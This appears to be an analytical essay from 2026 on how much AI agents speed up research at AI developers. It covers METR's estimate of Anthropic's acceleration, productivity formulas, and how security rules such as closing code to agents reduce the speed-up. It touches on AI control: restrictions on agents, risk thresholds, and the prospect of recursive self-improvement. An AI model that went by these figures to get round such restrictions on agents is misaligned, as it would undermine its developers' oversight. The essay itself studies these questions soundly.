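| Anthropic | Under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August | AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
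| OpenAI | An "automated research intern", announced in September 2026 | An ability, not a share of work |

At least part of the increase in Google's share of AI-written code came while most of its engineers still needed approval to use rival coding tools. The restriction didn't stop the increase, though it may have made the AI less useful. Google's percentage doesn't separate lines that a tool completed for an engineer from whole programs that an agent wrote alone.

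Anthropic counts only merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase, so the total excludes rejected drafts. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited the figure and that Anthropic published it days after filing to go public. Anthropic was less precise in its August risk report, stating that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production, according to Benzinga (2026).

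The 26 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's research automation index, which is closer to a measure of adoption in research. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on how well Claude judges its own contribution.

OpenAI says its "intern" can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in September that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These claims are about what the system can do and don't measure how much of OpenAI's research it does.

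### From lines of code to research

Besides writing code, a researcher has to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If Claude writes all the code for an experiment that tests a bad idea, the company's share of AI-written code goes up but its research does not advance.

The amount of code is no better a guide to productivity than the share written by AI. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

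Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July to work out what eight times the code would mean for research. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which in simplified notation is:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

If a researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their research output rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of working time they spend coding. A researcher who spends half the week coding then gets about 2.8 times as much done, and one who spends a quarter of it gets about 1.7 times as much.

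The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't, the gain is smaller. Suppose every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, and that coding and thinking each take half of a researcher's time. Even if code could be written instantly, the researcher could only run twice as many experiments, so the company would need at most twice as much code. Since Anthropic merged eight times as much, either code can replace some of the other work or much of the extra code has little value. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own and said that others at METR disagreed with it.

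When researchers work faster, AI progress doesn't speed up by the same amount. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a spring 2026 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress only about 1.75 times faster. The post's low-confidence guess was that the real speed-up in labour was about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering, which would have had a smaller effect on progress.

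### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In an autumn study, METR tried to measure progress directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks looking at internal test results, training data and staffing figures and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

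Part of the evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models.

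METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, Brinsa reports.

Employees reported a far bigger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of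 a day may still wait a week for the training run. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier company survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic has reasons to report both high and low figures. A high share of AI-written code helps advertise its product before a stock market listing. But its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as "dramatic acceleration", so a speedup of twofold or more would have consequences. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown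 calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, which limits what it shows about security. Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude for part of that earlier period, and the company tightened its security during 2026. The estimate therefore doesn't compare Anthropic with a company that has no AI, let alone one with the same AI and looser security rules. It does show that heavy security work and a large acceleration can happen in the same year at the same company.

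### Figures from other firms

The figures for ordinary software firms are harder to use. The share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026, but this measures growth across projects of every kind, including hobby projects. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, but that average covers only people who already use the tool, so it doesn't show how many programmers at a typical firm do. Uber's count of agent requests is also hard to interpret, because a request can be anything from a question to a day's work.

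The US Census Bureau asks firms in every industry whether they use AI. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share using it had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That figure is not comparable with Google's 75 per cent, which is a share of code, because the Census counts every firm that uses AI equally, however much it uses. A restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts the same as a software firm whose agents write nearly all its code.

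Surveys of programmers are a closer match, but the answers depend on the question. In a survey of technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning how much more useful the work is to the person's team. The two can differ a lot. For example, an engineer might use an agent to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but if nobody would have made the chart without AI, the team has gained little. Engineers with plentiful access to agents probably take on more work of this kind, which would make an AI developer's speed figures look better than its results.

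### How restrictions change the overall speed-up

A simple formula shows how a security rule can cost time at a company that uses AI heavily. It is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a whole program gains when one part of it runs faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + o)

Here p is the share of work open to AI, s is how many times faster AI makes that share, and o is the time approvals add, as a share of the original work time.

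Suppose a project takes 100 hours by hand, and an agent can help do 90 hours of that work in half the time. Those 90 hours become 45 and the other 10 don't change, so the project now takes 55 hours, an overall speed-up of 1.82 times. These values and the ones in the table are illustrative.

| Rule | p | s | o | Hours | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 55 | 1.82 |
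| Some code closed to agents | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Some code closed, plus approvals | 0.6 | 2 | 0.05 | 75 | 1.33 |
| Weaker tool only | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 70 | 1.43 |

Compartmentalisation lowers p, because the agent can't help with files it isn't allowed to open. A ban on rival tools lowers s if the in-house tool is worse. In this example, closing a third of the eligible work to agents reduces the overall speedup by the same amount as giving engineers a weaker tool for all of it. Someone who knew only that both companies had reached a speedup of 1.43 couldn't tell which rule was responsible, or whether either company had such a rule. A developer that runs its own model can avoid some of this loss.

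The same restriction also slows a project more as agents improve. If agents do their share of the work eight times as fast, the unrestricted project takes about 21 hours. Closing a third of the eligible work to agents raises that to about 48 hours, more than twice as long. With the slower agents, the same restriction lengthened the project by only about a quarter. A company that keeps agents out of 40 per cent of its work can't speed up by more than a factor of 2.5, however good the agents become.

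The formula treats approval time as lost, although an engineer may do something else while waiting. It also ignores computing power. If a project has to wait two weeks for a training run, neither faster coding nor a rule that slows coding down changes the finishing date much.

### The same developer with looser rules

Suppose an AI developer with the restrictions in the table's third row gets a speed-up of 1.33 from AI, while a payroll software firm gets 1.25. The developer gains more from AI than the software firm does, but its security rules make a project take 75 hours instead of 55. It therefore loses more than a quarter of its possible output, and comparing it with the payroll firm doesn't show this loss.

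The comparison can also overstate the effect of security rules. If the developer were behind the payroll firm, the reason might be that research is harder to hand over to an agent than payroll software development. Isolating the effect of the rules requires comparing the developer with the same developer under looser rules.

AI developers have several advantages over software firms that could hide a large reduction in AI use caused by security rules. Their staff often get better models before customers do, which raises s in the formula. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training Model 2 and two more unreleased models.

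AI developers also employ people who know unusually well what a model can and can't do, and who may have joined because they wanted to work with AI. These people would probably use AI heavily at other software firms too.

Computing supply mostly favours AI developers as well. A company that owns its model pays only what it costs to run, while a customer pays the vendor's price and may, like Uber, cap each employee's spending. But Google's internal tools reportedly have capacity limits, so the advantage isn't universal.

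Managers at AI developers may also push harder for AI use. Google reportedly counted AI use in performance reviews, which gives engineers a reason to use an agent even for jobs they could do faster alone. Such pressure can raise the share of code written by AI, a figure that companies publish, without raising output. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

An experiment would be the best way to separate these effects, but experiments on AI use have become harder to run. METR's 2025 study gave experienced open-source developers some tasks with AI and some without, and found that AI made them about 20 per cent slower. A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without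 AI, and that those who did take part held back some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. The researchers concluded that the new data probably understated the benefit and missed many of the heaviest users.

A study of security rules could avoid the worst of these problems, because nobody would have to give up AI. When a developer opens a repository to agents, or lets staff use a rival's tool, it could give access to randomly chosen teams first and to the others two months later. The teams would have the same employer, models and managers, so the difference in their finished work would be a fair estimate of how much the rule had reduced output. The developer could count completed experiments or fixed bugs, since time on task would be a poor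 measure for the reason METR found.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a poor substitute for such an experiment, because the company stopped training, evaluation and some use of agents at the same time. Anthropic's security effort has the same problem, because it moved engineers off product work while adding controls on agents.

### Product engineers and researchers on secret projects

A developer could also report a company-wide average like Anthropic's even if its most secret projects used no AI. Suppose product teams produce 95 per cent of a developer's code, and AI writes 85 per cent of that. If researchers on closed projects write the remaining 5 per cent entirely by hand, AI still writes about 81 per cent of the company's code.

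Nothing suggests that Anthropic is such a case. One of its researchers told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. Anthropic's researchers clearly use AI a good deal, but it is less clear whether those on the most guarded projects use it as much as their colleagues who build products.

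None of the company-wide figures separates the two groups. Redwood Research guessed 1.75 for research engineering and 1.55 overall, which separates kinds of work, but research engineering can be on a project that everyone in the company may read about. At Google the difference may even be reversed, since some of the teams building Gemini could use Claude Code when most product engineers couldn't.

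METR has seen data that might help. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the data included staff surveys broken down by team, and counts of code and proposed code changes for the whole company and some research teams. Even a full table of these figures would need careful reading. A research team might use less AI because its code is closed to agents, or because its work is mostly thinking about results.

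Similar evidence from OpenAI seems likely to take longer. Of the four organisations OpenAI has allowed to assess its safety work, only two seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's Slack, according to a critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Assessors who can't talk to researchers will have trouble finding out what slows their work.

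On the day METR published its report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He also defended the redactions in METR's report, so Anthropic's analysis probably won't show which research teams gain most from AI.
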